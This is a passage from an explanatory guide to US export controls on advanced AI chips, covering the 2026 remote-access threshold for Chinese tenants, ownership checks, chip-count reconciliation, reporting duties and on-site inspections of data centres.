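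BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It argued that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run recommendations at one time of day and train a language model at another. If a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H200s and says that 600 run recommendations, the other 400 are well below the threshold. The operator needs evidence for that split, such as separate servers for the two kinds of work and a contract that limits what the retailer can do on each. The retailer's description of its own business is not enough, since a company that runs a shop may also develop AI models.

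Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule's publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so an operator that applies in late January is taking a considerable risk. BIS says that those that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". An operator could presumably reduce the service to 12,000,000 TPP or less instead, since BIS requires a licence only for larger volumes.

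Anyone relying on the 90 days should be able to prove that the service had already started. Invoices and usage logs are better evidence than a contract, which the parties could have backdated or signed months before the tenant used any chips.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity. Its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3 chips.

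| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Eight-chip servers needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |

The 758th H200 brings the total to 12,000,656, which exceeds the threshold by less than the rounding in Nvidia's published speed, so an operator should leave a larger margin.

A site with 700 H200s, no other advanced chips and no links to other sites cannot exceed the threshold, whoever its tenants are. At a larger site, a checker has to find out how many chips the Chinese tenants can use.

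It is less clear whether the operator has to add together the computing power of its Chinese tenants. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers once to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere for "companies". Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H200s each would have about 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million between them. Adding the totals is safer, because the threshold is an "aggregate" and BIS describes the control in terms of what the data centre provides.

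Suppose a Singapore company owns 2,000 H200s in Malaysia, all delivered before November 2026. A start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen has rented 900 of them, about 14.2 million TPP, since August. The operator has 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence or cut the start-up back to 757 chips. If the start-up had rented 600 chips in August and another 300 in December, it would have been below the threshold when BIS published the rule. The 90-day period would not apply, and the operator would have needed a licence before letting the start-up exceed the threshold in December.

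TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing, so renting 1,000 H200s for a weekend exceeds the threshold but renting 700 for three years does not. Tenants can do a lot below the threshold if they take longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which are about as fast as H200s at this arithmetic. With 757 chips, that would take about five months. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, although splitting one training run between them would be slow and awkward.

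The threshold therefore makes it harder to train the largest models abroad but still allows useful smaller ones. BIS might lower the threshold, which would then cover many more small data centres and customers.

### The five countries

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The journalist Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so a checker should confirm that the list is current.

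The exemption for American companies depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a local subsidiary of an American cloud company can qualify, but a Malaysian company with American minority shareholders cannot. The exemption also depends on monthly reports under § 743.10. Stan says the exempt companies file them, but Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, which is often a different company.

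Morrison Foerster says the exemption covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". A Malaysian chip owner might argue that it needs no licence because its only tenant is American. This argument looks weak because BIS has traditionally treated cloud customers as buying a service rather than receiving the chips. A checker should ask whether BIS has accepted the argument in writing.

American ownership does not exempt an operator from § 744.24. Providing 1,000 H200s to a Chinese tenant from an American company's data centre in Thailand requires a licence under § 744.24, even though delivering the chips to Thailand did not require one under the five-country rule.

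### Checking who a tenant is

Many cloud operators ask new customers to tick a box saying they are not from a restricted country. This may be enough for a German bank with published accounts, because the operator can check the answer in a few minutes. But a Chinese company that wants chips will tick the box too, so the operator learns nothing from its answer.

A better check starts with the tenant's entry in the official company register, which the operator should get directly from the register. The operator then follows the shareholdings upwards until it reaches a company that no other company controls. Audited accounts can save time, since international accounting standards require a company to name its parent and its ultimate parent. The LEI system, a global database of company identification numbers, also records parent companies, but companies supply this information themselves and can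 decline to name a parent in some circumstances.

Tracing a tenant's owners often leads to places such as the Cayman Islands, where the public register contains little information about shareholders. The operator can then ask the tenant for a certified copy of the shareholder register and a chart of the whole group. If the tenant won't provide them, the operator should refuse to rent out a large number of chips.

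Once a checker has identified the ultimate parent, they still need to find out where it has its headquarters, because the test depends on that and not on where the company is incorporated. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. A start-up is harder to judge if it moved its registered office from Shanghai to Singapore while its founders and most of its engineers stayed in Shanghai. A checker should look at where the senior managers work and where the board meets, and treat a Singapore address with two employees as a warning.

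Chinese investment does not automatically make a tenant Chinese. For example, a company headquartered in Singapore with a 30% shareholder in Beijing may have no Chinese parent. BIS still expects operators to look at ownership and control, and a large Chinese shareholder is a good reason to ask who will actually use the chips.

The operator can also check the tenant's statements against its behaviour. Payments from a bank account in Hong Kong or administrators who always log in from Beijing would need an explanation. Logins from Singapore are weaker evidence of where the tenant is, since anyone can route a connection through another country.

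Self-certification is weakest when the tenant is a reseller, because the operator needs to know about the reseller's customers even if the reseller's own ownership is clear. A contract can require the reseller to carry out the same checks, give the operator the names of its large customers and let an auditor see its records. A reseller that treats its customer list as a trade secret could show the list to an independent auditor instead.

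Customers can also avoid the checks by splitting an order between accounts. Ten accounts with 80 H200s each look small, but together they have 12.7 million TPP. The operator can look for accounts that share a payment card, an administrator or a data store. Light checks on customers who rent a few chips and full checks on those who rent hundreds make sense, provided that someone looks for connections between the small accounts.

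A checker who later reviews the operator's work should pick some tenants and repeat the search independently, because signed forms show only that the operator collected them. If a public register shows that a tenant's parent company is in Shenzhen but the operator's file lists Singapore, the operator either didn't look or avoided finding out.

### H200-class chips in China

Some conditions apply only to particular deals. The most detailed published set is in the January 2026 policy on chips for China and Macau. For case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security required chips to stay within the TPP ceiling of 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 does not.

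The policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments of these chips to China from other countries, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. This helps verification because the chips should appear in US export filings.

Before the exporter ships the chips, an independent laboratory must confirm their performance. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. A company from a D:5 country or Macau cannot control it. The laboratory can test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter must then find another before it can use the case-by-case policy again. The tests can reveal that a chip is faster than the exporter says, but not where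 it goes after it leaves the laboratory.

BIS also capped the volume. The preamble limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If a company has sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it can send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The text of the rule instead measures the 50% in aggregate TPP. The limit is the same for a single model, since every chip has the same TPP. It could differ for an application that covers several models, because a company might offset heavy Chinese sales of one chip with American sales of another.

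The American total covers the period from the product's launch to the date of the application, so the cap rises as a chip gets older. Someone checking a data centre in China can't verify any of this without the exporter's sales records.

The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that the chips are not for weapons or for military or military-intelligence users. It must describe the buyer's physical security and the buyer's procedures for checking customers. The list of remote users it submits covers eight places, a narrower set than Country Group D:5.

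If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify two further commitments about models trained on them. The buyer and its cloud customers must get BIS's agreement before passing a model's weights to any user not disclosed on the licence. They also must not give prohibited parties, such as military users, remote access to anything trained on the chips.

A cloud company probably cannot guarantee either. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and BIS's paragraph on weights, unlike the 2025 rule, does not exempt such releases. If a tenant turns its model into a public chatbot, an army officer could sign up with a private email address. A checker can confirm that the contracts contain the promises and look for open releases by the tenants. Beyond that, the buyer mostly relies on its customers, and the exporter on the buyer.

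BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year, few enough for officials to examine individually.

The January policy left in place BIS's presumption that it will refuse a licence for a Chinese company to own advanced chips outside China. Under the November rule, however, BIS decides case by case whether a data centre can rent the same chips to that company. An application under § 744.24 to rent the chips to the company may therefore have a better chance than one to sell them.

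### The approvals for G42 and Humain

Data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need licences for advanced chips even when they have no Chinese tenants. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had approved chip purchases by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

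The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the announcement did not list them. An outsider could not tell from it which customers the companies may serve, what they must report and how often, or whether American officials can inspect their sites. Those details would be in the licences and any accompanying agreements, and BIS does not normally publish individual licences.

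The announcement alone is enough to check whether G42 bought more than its allowance, but not whether it complied with the other terms. Even the allowance needs interpretation, since "the equivalent of" 35,000 chips could include different numbers of other models. Later licences may also have raised either company's limit or changed its conditions, so anyone checking would need to ask about them.

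Section 744.24 applies to both companies regardless of any quantity stated in their licences. Even if each chip had no more than the B200's 36,000 TPP, 334 chips, less than 1% of a 35,000-chip purchase, would cross the threshold. A licence might permit Chinese customers above that level, but the company would have to show the clause that does so.

### The argument over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies could already receive advanced chips only under licence, even at their offices outside China. As in the 2025 rule, BIS cites the risk that models could help with weapons development and cyberattacks, and a model can do these things equally well whether it is trained in Malaysia or Beijing.

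This is a strong argument for some control on remote access, since a limit on chips loses much of its effect if the buyer can rent them elsewhere. It gives less support to the exact threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. BIS does not explain in its summary of the rule why the danger begins there, and a Chinese company can still train a capable model below it.

Lawyers have focused on how the rule fits with BIS's 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also took the view that letting foreigners remotely use software on American servers was not an export as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

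Wiley Rein say the new rule "materially narrows" this position, but do not think it entirely overturns it. BIS can still say that a tenant who logs in receives no export, because § 744.24 controls the supply of the chips to the data centre. But the distinction makes little practical difference to an operator with Chinese customers above the threshold, because it can't buy new chips for them, or give them existing ones, without a licence.

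The older opinions matter more for past conduct. Morrison Foerster says BIS's new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a reasonable defence, which BIS supports by describing the November controls as "new". The defence has limits, because BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could need a licence if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes. A checker reviewing a contract from early 2026 should therefore ask what the tenant was doing as well as where it came from.

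The rule has also drawn criticism over who wrote it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. This doesn't make the rule invalid, but operators may have trouble getting quick answers about the wording from an agency that did not write it.

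The commercial cost may be large. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. These are early figures from one research firm, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

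SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. This estimate supports the licence requirement for the five countries if the chips passed through them. It is weaker support for § 744.24, because a company that has smuggled chips into China does not need to rent them abroad.

BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The 90-day period for existing services ends only 29 days later, so operators with Chinese tenants will probably have to obtain licences under the present wording, even if BIS later changes it.

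## Counting chips and filing reports

The 2025 caps, the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the purchase limits for G42 and Humain all depend on knowing how many chips an operator has and where they are. Usually the operator has this information. A checker starts with the operator's count and compares it with records that other companies and governments keep for their own purposes.

### What a complete chip account contains

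A chip account works like a bank statement. For each facility, it starts with the chips on site at the beginning of the period, adds the ones that came in and subtracts the ones that left:

closing stock = opening stock + received + moved in − moved out − resold − destroyed − lost or stolen

The closing stock should equal the total number of chips installed in servers, in storage and away for repair. A failed chip stays in the account until someone destroys it or the maker takes it back.

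The account also needs to include how many chips the operator has bought and how many BIS has approved for export, so that a checker knows how many to expect. If an operator has bought 2,000 chips, BIS has approved 1,500 and the site has received 1,000, then 500 approved chips should still be with the supplier or on their way.

Chip transfers between two sites of the same company should cancel out. If a site in Johor sent 80 chips to one in Jakarta in May, the Jakarta account should show 80 arriving.

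Totals aren't enough, because an operator that had lost 100 H200s could buy 100 second-hand ones and report the right number. The account should list each chip's serial number. Many companies track servers instead, but someone could take two chips out of an eight-chip server without changing the number of servers.

### Who had to report, and when

BIS has written three sets of reporting duties for AI data centres and their suppliers since October 2024.

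| Rule | Who reports | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 rule | Approved data centre | Stock, deliveries, customers and their use of the chips | 15 January and 15 July |
| October 2024 rule | Reexporter | Goods sent to each approved data centre | 15 January and 15 July |
| AI Diffusion Rule | UVEU or NVEU | Chip count for the whole corporate group | 1 February and 1 August |
| AI Diffusion Rule | UVEU | Chip transfers between countries, and data centres in new countries | 60 days before |
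| AI Diffusion Rule | UVEU | First shipment to a new data centre | 180 days before |
| AI Diffusion Rule | UVEU or NVEU | Theft, loss or tampering | Within 30 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule | UVEU or NVEU | Any condition not met | No stated deadline |
| November 2026 rule, § 743.10 | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Deliveries to American companies in the five countries | Monthly, according to press accounts |

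Only the duty in § 743.10 is certainly in force. The duties from the AI Diffusion Rule ended when BIS rescinded it, and those from October 2024 apply only if BIS restored that version of the programme. A Japanese news report on the November rule, 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), states that BIS deleted the data-centre VEU system. This agrees with Gayed's reading, but the article treats the system as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so its statement may apply only to the 2025 version. If BIS restored the October 2024 version, the next reports are due on 15 January 2027.

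An individual licence can set its own reporting dates, so a checker should read the licence before relying on the dates in the table.

### The October 2024 reports

The October 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) required each approved data centre to report its current stock, the date of each delivery and the recipient's name. The data centre also had to describe how it was using its computing power, list its customers and describe what each one did.

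The customer list would still be useful today. According to 日本時事新聞, BIS now says that its older controls already cover a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of the computing power. A checker could test for that with a list of customers and their shares of the computing power.

Reexporters, such as a Taiwanese company sending servers to an approved data centre in the United Arab Emirates, had to file reports on the same dates, giving the data centre's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and classification of the goods. BIS would then have had accounts of the same delivery from two companies. BIS also said in the preamble that reexporters must name intermediate consignees, the companies that handle goods on the way, but it left this requirement out of the regulation. The omission is significant because a forwarder's warehouse is an obvious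 place for chips to go missing.

Companies exporting directly from the United States did not have to file these half-yearly reports, but they had to keep the certifications and shipment notices. BIS could look for their shipments in US export filings.

The July report covered 1 January to 30 June, and the January report covered 30 June to 31 December. A server that arrived on 30 June belonged in both, so anyone adding the two reports together should check for deliveries on that date. BIS gave only a postal address for the reports, so an operator's proof of filing would probably be a courier's receipt.

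BIS replaced this version on 13 January 2025, two days before the first reports would have been due.

### The 2025 chip count

In Supplement No. 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required more detail about chips than in its October 2024 rule, but less about customers. Every six months, a company had to report the chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries had bought, those approved for export to each country, those they had sent elsewhere and to whom, and those installed. It also had to report the group's total computing power, including chips received but not yet installed, and account for chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. The October 2024 rule had not required companies to report losses. The half-yearly count did not include a customer list, so BIS would have had to request one separately.

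The wording seems to contain a drafting mistake. The paragraph calls for "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" but excludes installed chips in "countries not listed" among the 19 favoured places. A literal reading would have let an operator leave out its data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and India, where the 25% and 7% caps applied. The total for computing power did include those countries, so their chips would still have been counted, though perhaps not site by site.

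A total in TPP is a poor substitute for a list of chips, because an inspector who knew only the total would not know how many to look for. For example, a thousand B200s have a total TPP of 36 million, and so do 2,274 H200s, to within a hundredth of a percent.

The first count would have been due on 1 August 2025, but BIS had announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

Half-yearly counts can also miss chips that are moved and returned between counts. An operator could have moved 5,000 chips from Germany to Malaysia on 2 February and brought them back in late July, and both counts would have shown the same stock in each country. The report was also supposed to list transfers, but an operator hiding the move could omit them. The 60-day rule required a UVEU to notify BIS before each journey, and BIS could then require a licence or add conditions. If freight records showed that the chips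 left on 2 February, BIS should have received the notice by 4 December.

BIS put the 30-day limit for reporting theft, loss and tampering in its paragraph on shipping, so the limit may not have covered chips stolen from a server room a year after delivery. BIS also did not say whether the 30 days ran from the theft or from its discovery, which could be months apart if the chips were in storage.

An operator also had to tell BIS if it had ever failed to meet any condition. This covered not only missing chips but also lapses such as a late security assessment or a technician with no vetting file. An operator that reported a serious breach risked losing its status, so a checker should not treat the absence of such notices as evidence of compliance.

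### How long operators must keep records

Supplement No. 10 required operators to keep all related records for five years and to produce them when BIS asked, including during an end-use check. It did not say when the five years began. The EAR's general rule, in part 762, starts the period at the latest of several events, including the export and any reexport or diversion the company knows about.

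Five years can be too short for a chip account if the operator counts from the delivery date. If a chip was delivered in January 2027, the operator could throw away its papers in January 2032, when the chip might still be running or about to be sold. An operator that wants to prove where its chips went should keep the purchase and delivery papers until five years after each chip leaves.

### The monthly reports under § 743.10

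The exemption for American companies in the five countries depends on these reports. 日本時事新聞 and Morrison Foerster both say the exporter must file them, so an American cloud company that buys servers for Malaysia should ask its supplier for copies.

The reports must give the name, address and telephone number of each party to the transaction and its ultimate parent. They must also give the final destination and the product's name, classification number and TPP. The information about the ultimate parent is especially useful because the exemption depends on that company, and a checker can look it up.

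The date of the first report is uncertain. Gayed says both that the first monthly reporting "cycle" began on 1 December 2026 and that the first "deadline" fell on that day. An exporter that delivered servers to Malaysia on 25 November may already be late if 1 December was the deadline, but may have nothing to file until January if the first period only began then. No other account of the rule gives the date, and an investment newsletter is not enough to support a finding that an exporter missed the deadline. The text of § 743.10, in the Federal Register at 91 FR 74970 to 74999, should settle both the date and the monthly interval.

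BIS expects the November rule to add a net 970 or so reports a year, according to 日本時事新聞. These would take 440 hours, or about 27 minutes each, which is enough time to copy shipment details from an invoice but not to trace an unfamiliar customer's owners through three countries.

These reports fill one important gap by covering servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. But they record how many chips a company receives, not how many it still has. If an American company receives 1,000 chips and someone later smuggles 100 of them to China, the monthly report will still correctly show 1,000 received.

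The exemption for commercial recommender systems also depends on reporting, according to 日本時事新聞. An operator that leaves a Chinese retailer's recommendation servers out of its 12,000,000 TPP total should therefore be able to produce both the report and evidence of what the servers do.

### Records that do not come from the operator

US exporters file details of their shipments electronically with the government. A filing names the exporter, the recipient and the destination country, and gives the quantity, value, classification number and type of licence. It does not normally give serial numbers. US law keeps individual filings confidential, so an outside checker has to ask the exporter for copies.

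The government added codes C76 and C77 in January 2025. They would let an official find every shipment that an exporter claimed was going to a UVEU or an NVEU. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, the filing system rejects entries that break a code's rules. For example, an exporter could not use either code for a shipment to China or Macau. The goods permitted under C76 depended on each company's entry in Supplement No. 7.

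The codes are now useful only for checking past shipments, because the two types of approval almost certainly no longer exist. A filing under either code would prove only that the exporter claimed the recipient had the approval. Matching a shipment to a building could also be difficult, because an NVEU could use its corporate address in the public list instead of the data centre's.

Customs records in the importing country cover goods from everywhere, including Taiwan. But customs officers may count a server with eight chips as one unit, and the tariff code may not show which chips are inside. A company's own customs broker usually fills in the declaration, so the declaration is only partly independent of the operator.

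Serial numbers are the best way to follow a particular chip. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, so its records may show only that a chip went to a factory in Taiwan. The server maker or distributor is more likely to know who bought the finished machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also tightened chip factories' reporting on newer customers. Those reports could help identify chips from a little-known designer, but a factory does not usually know which data centre will end up with them.

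### A reconciliation with numbers

Suppose a Malaysian company runs one data centre, in Johor, under a licence that requires a chip count on 30 June 2027. All its chips are H200s in servers of eight. The company reports that it has received 9,640 chips since it opened. It says it has installed 9,280, put 240 in storage, sent 80 back to the maker for repair and destroyed 40. These figures add up to 9,640, so the report is internally consistent.

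The checker then obtains three other records for the same period:

| Record | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's serial numbers for this customer | 1,250 | 10,024, including 24 replacements |
| US export filings | 700 | 5,600 |
| Malaysian import declarations | 1,240 | 9,920 |
| Operator's report of chips received | 1,205 | 9,640 |

The maker's list has 384 more chips than the operator's. Replacements account for 24 of them, because the maker gave each new chip its own number while the operator counted the old chip and its replacement as one. Another 80 chips, in ten servers, left the United States on 28 June and reached Malaysia in July. The remaining 280 chips, in 35 servers, cleared Malaysian customs but are not in the operator's report.

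A checker with only the US filings would have missed this, because the operator also received 550 servers directly from Taiwan and so reports far more chips than the filings contain. Sorting the deliveries by origin shows that the operator's delivery log has all 550 servers from Taiwan, but only 655 of the 690 that had arrived from the United States. The missing 35 match a single consignment that cleared customs on 12 May.

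There are several innocent explanations. The servers may still be in a freight company's warehouse because the data centre has no room for them. The operator may have opened a second building that whoever wrote the report forgot to include. Or the operator may have returned the whole consignment to the supplier as faulty. A delay in updating the log is less likely, since seven weeks had passed.

The worrying explanation is that the operator, or someone using its name, sent the servers to China. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion", but credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). The gap is less than 3% of the chips that cleared customs, but a checker should not dismiss it as too small to matter, because a smuggler who took a few servers from each large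 order would leave gaps of about this size.

The most useful document is the carrier's proof of delivery for the May consignment, which should show where the driver left the servers, when, and who signed for them. The checker should get it from the carrier, because the operator could alter its own copy. If the address is a warehouse, there should be storage bills from May onwards. If it is a second building, the serial numbers should match the servers there. If the servers were returned to the supplier, there should be a credit note and an outgoing customs declaration. Malaysia announced in July 2025 that it would require permits for trade in high-end American AI chips, so a checker can ask for the permit too.

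A delivery address with no connection to the operator, or missing proof of delivery, would be strong grounds for suspecting diversion. Even a good delivery record proves only that the servers arrived in May, so someone still needs to see them or check their location remotely.

### Errors that a self-reported count can hide

The Johor report balanced because the operator had left the missing servers out from the start. Other errors can leave the arithmetic intact in different ways:

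| What the operator did | Why its count still adds up | Records that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a site or subsidiary | Each site in the report balances | Company registers, leases and electricity contracts |
| Wrote off working chips and sold them | The write-off explains the smaller stock | The recycler's serial numbers, or a later warranty claim |
| Moved the same chips between two sites for the count | Each site has the right number on its counting day | Serial numbers and freight records |
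| Swapped new chips for older ones | The number of chips stays the same | The maker's record of the model for each serial number |

Some of these records can reveal much smaller errors than others. Electricity bills would probably reveal a whole data centre that the operator had left out, but not the gap in Johor. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 35 missing servers would use at most about 0.35 megawatts, compared with nearly 12 megawatts for the servers in the operator's report. Ordinary changes in how heavily customers use the chips could easily shift power use by more than that.

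Two records that agree may have the same source. If a distributor helps an operator divert chips, it can leave the same servers off its sales list. The checker then has to go to the company that sold the servers to the distributor.

An operator can use leasing to lower its chip count without making a false statement. The 2025 caps covered chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. If an operator sold 10,000 chips to an unrelated finance company and rented them back, they would no longer count towards its total, even though they had not moved. A checker should ask for lease agreements as well as purchase records. Lenders can also help, because a bank that accepts chips as security for a loan has good reason to keep its own list of serial numbers.

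## Audits and on-site inspections

Comparing records can reveal a gap, such as the 280 chips in the Johor example, but someone still has to visit the site to find out whether the chips are there. Operators hire private assessors to test whether their data centres are secure. US officials check where the goods are and who uses them. Chip makers and host governments also visit sites for their own reasons.

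### What a private assessor tests

In Supplement No. 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on firms that already worked for FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Such a firm first needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which examines its staff, methods and independence against an international standard for inspection bodies. FedRAMP's programme office then decides whether to recognise the firm. BIS also required the firm to have already certified a cloud company at the High level, which probably left a few dozen firms at most.

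Under the procedure that FedRAMP used when BIS wrote this condition, the cloud company first writes a security plan that defines the system's boundary and explains how the company meets each of about 410 security controls. The assessor then reads the company's policies, interviews staff, visits the site and scans the machines for known weaknesses. Its testers also try to break in, as an outsider or a dishonest customer might.

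The assessor's report lists the controls that failed and how serious each failure is, and the company sets dates for fixing them. An official at a government agency that wants to use the service then uses this information to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In later years the assessor retests only some of the controls. FedRAMP began moving to more automated checks in 2025, so anyone checking a certificate should ask which procedure was used to issue it.

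A system can therefore pass with known faults, as long as an official has accepted them. BIS's version required the operator to make the assessor's yearly attestation available to BIS, but did not say who would decide whether to accept any remaining faults. A checker should ask for the full report and the list of open faults as well as the signed attestation.

The attestation also covered only "the above NIST 800-53 requirements", meaning FedRAMP High and the nine extra controls. It did not cover the conditions on windows, guards and alarm response times, or the requirement for procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, which all came later in the same paragraph. FedRAMP has its own rules on doors and visitors, so an assessor would have looked at some physical security, but could have signed without checking alarm response times.

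An assessor does not normally count an operator's chips for export-control purposes. FedRAMP requires an inventory of the system's equipment, and the assessor tests its accuracy. But the inventory covers only equipment inside the boundary the operator drew, so it may omit chips in a warehouse or a second building. BIS addressed the chip count in a separate paragraph, which did not require an outside assessor to confirm the figures.

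The assessor also does not check who owns the company's tenants, only that they log in securely, so a Chinese military contractor with secure logins would not be flagged. The assessor does not check how much of the company's computing power is abroad or whether a tenant has trained a model that BIS restricts.

### The operator as the assessor's client

The operator chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, so an assessor known for giving failing grades may lose clients. Without lying, an assessor can favour the operator by accepting a narrow scope for the audit or by rating a serious fault as moderate.

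The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random. Those auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to pass a factory that was over the emissions limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

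The same changes might help less with data centres, because a judgement about computer security is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading. Still, BIS could copy most of the changes cheaply by picking the assessor from the accredited firms, collecting the fee from the operator and passing it to the assessor, and receiving the report at the same time as the operator.

FedRAMP can withdraw its recognition of an accredited assessor. That threat deters gross misconduct more than leniency, which is hard to prove from a report.

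### What US officials can ask to see

The US government can inspect a data centre before its operator has any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lists "the need for an on-site review prior to approval" among the factors that the End-User Review Committee considers, so the committee can approve a data centre that no US official has visited.

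An early visit can show whether an operator's plans are plausible, though not whether it will keep its promises. An operator that plans to install 10,000 H200s at a site needs about 12.5 megawatts for the servers alone, at 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server. If the site's grid connection supplies 3 megawatts, the officials should ask where the rest of the chips are going. They can also ask the staff who screen tenants to work through a real application.

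Most people use "end-use check" to mean the check after shipment. BIS has export control officers at some US embassies and consulates, and it sends other agents from the United States. Sometimes embassy trade staff do the check instead. Inspectors normally bring the exporter's description of the goods, ask to see the goods, compare serial numbers, and ask who uses the goods and for what. At a data centre, they should also ask for the tenant list and the delivery papers.

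Under the October 2024 version of the VEU programme, operators agreed in advance to further reviews. BIS said it would review their records "on a periodic basis" but did not set an interval. Operators also had to allow on-site reviews on request, covering their certifications and half-yearly reports, so an inspector could compare the reported stock and customers with what was there.

However, the wording refers to reviewing information, so an uncooperative operator might have argued that it let inspectors read files but not open server racks. Supplement No. 10 left less room for that argument because it required operators to cooperate with BIS's "auditing of records and facilities". An operator with an ordinary licence has agreed to the terms of that licence, so a checker should look for a clause that covers the equipment itself, including any in storage.

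### Why the host government has to agree

A BIS agent has no power to enter a building in Malaysia. The operator can invite the agent in, but many governments object to foreign officials investigating companies on their territory without permission. A US inspection therefore usually needs consent from both the operator and the host government, and an operator's signature on an application provides only the operator's consent.

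In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went beyond seeking assurances from host governments and required them to have an arrangement with the United States before operators outside the 19 favoured places could qualify as National Validated End Users. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the operator's status.

BIS had already faced this problem with the original VEU programme in China. In September 2008, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had approved Chinese companies for the programme without agreeing with the Chinese government on how on-site reviews would work. The companies had agreed to the reviews. An existing understanding between the two governments covered visits to check licensed goods, but GAO doubted that it was enough for reviews of VEU companies.

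GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the VEU programme in China until it had an agreement with the Chinese government and procedures for the reviews. Commerce disagreed and kept the programme running. The two governments agreed on terms for VEU visits in early 2009, which suggests that GAO had identified a real gap, even if suspension was not the only way to close it.

GAO reported on chip controls again in December 2024, but focused mainly on how Commerce had written the rules and helped companies follow them. Auditors have had little chance to examine inspections under the data-centre programme, given its short life.

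A host government can also weaken a visit by delaying it. If its officials need two weeks to arrange the date, the operator will probably have two weeks' notice. That may not matter for installed servers, which are hard to move, but it matters more for chips still in boxes.

### How many sites BIS can visit

BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, and one of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers and other US staff carried out somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year worldwide, covering every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave BIS about $235 million, up from $191 million. This money also has to pay for licensing and domestic investigations.

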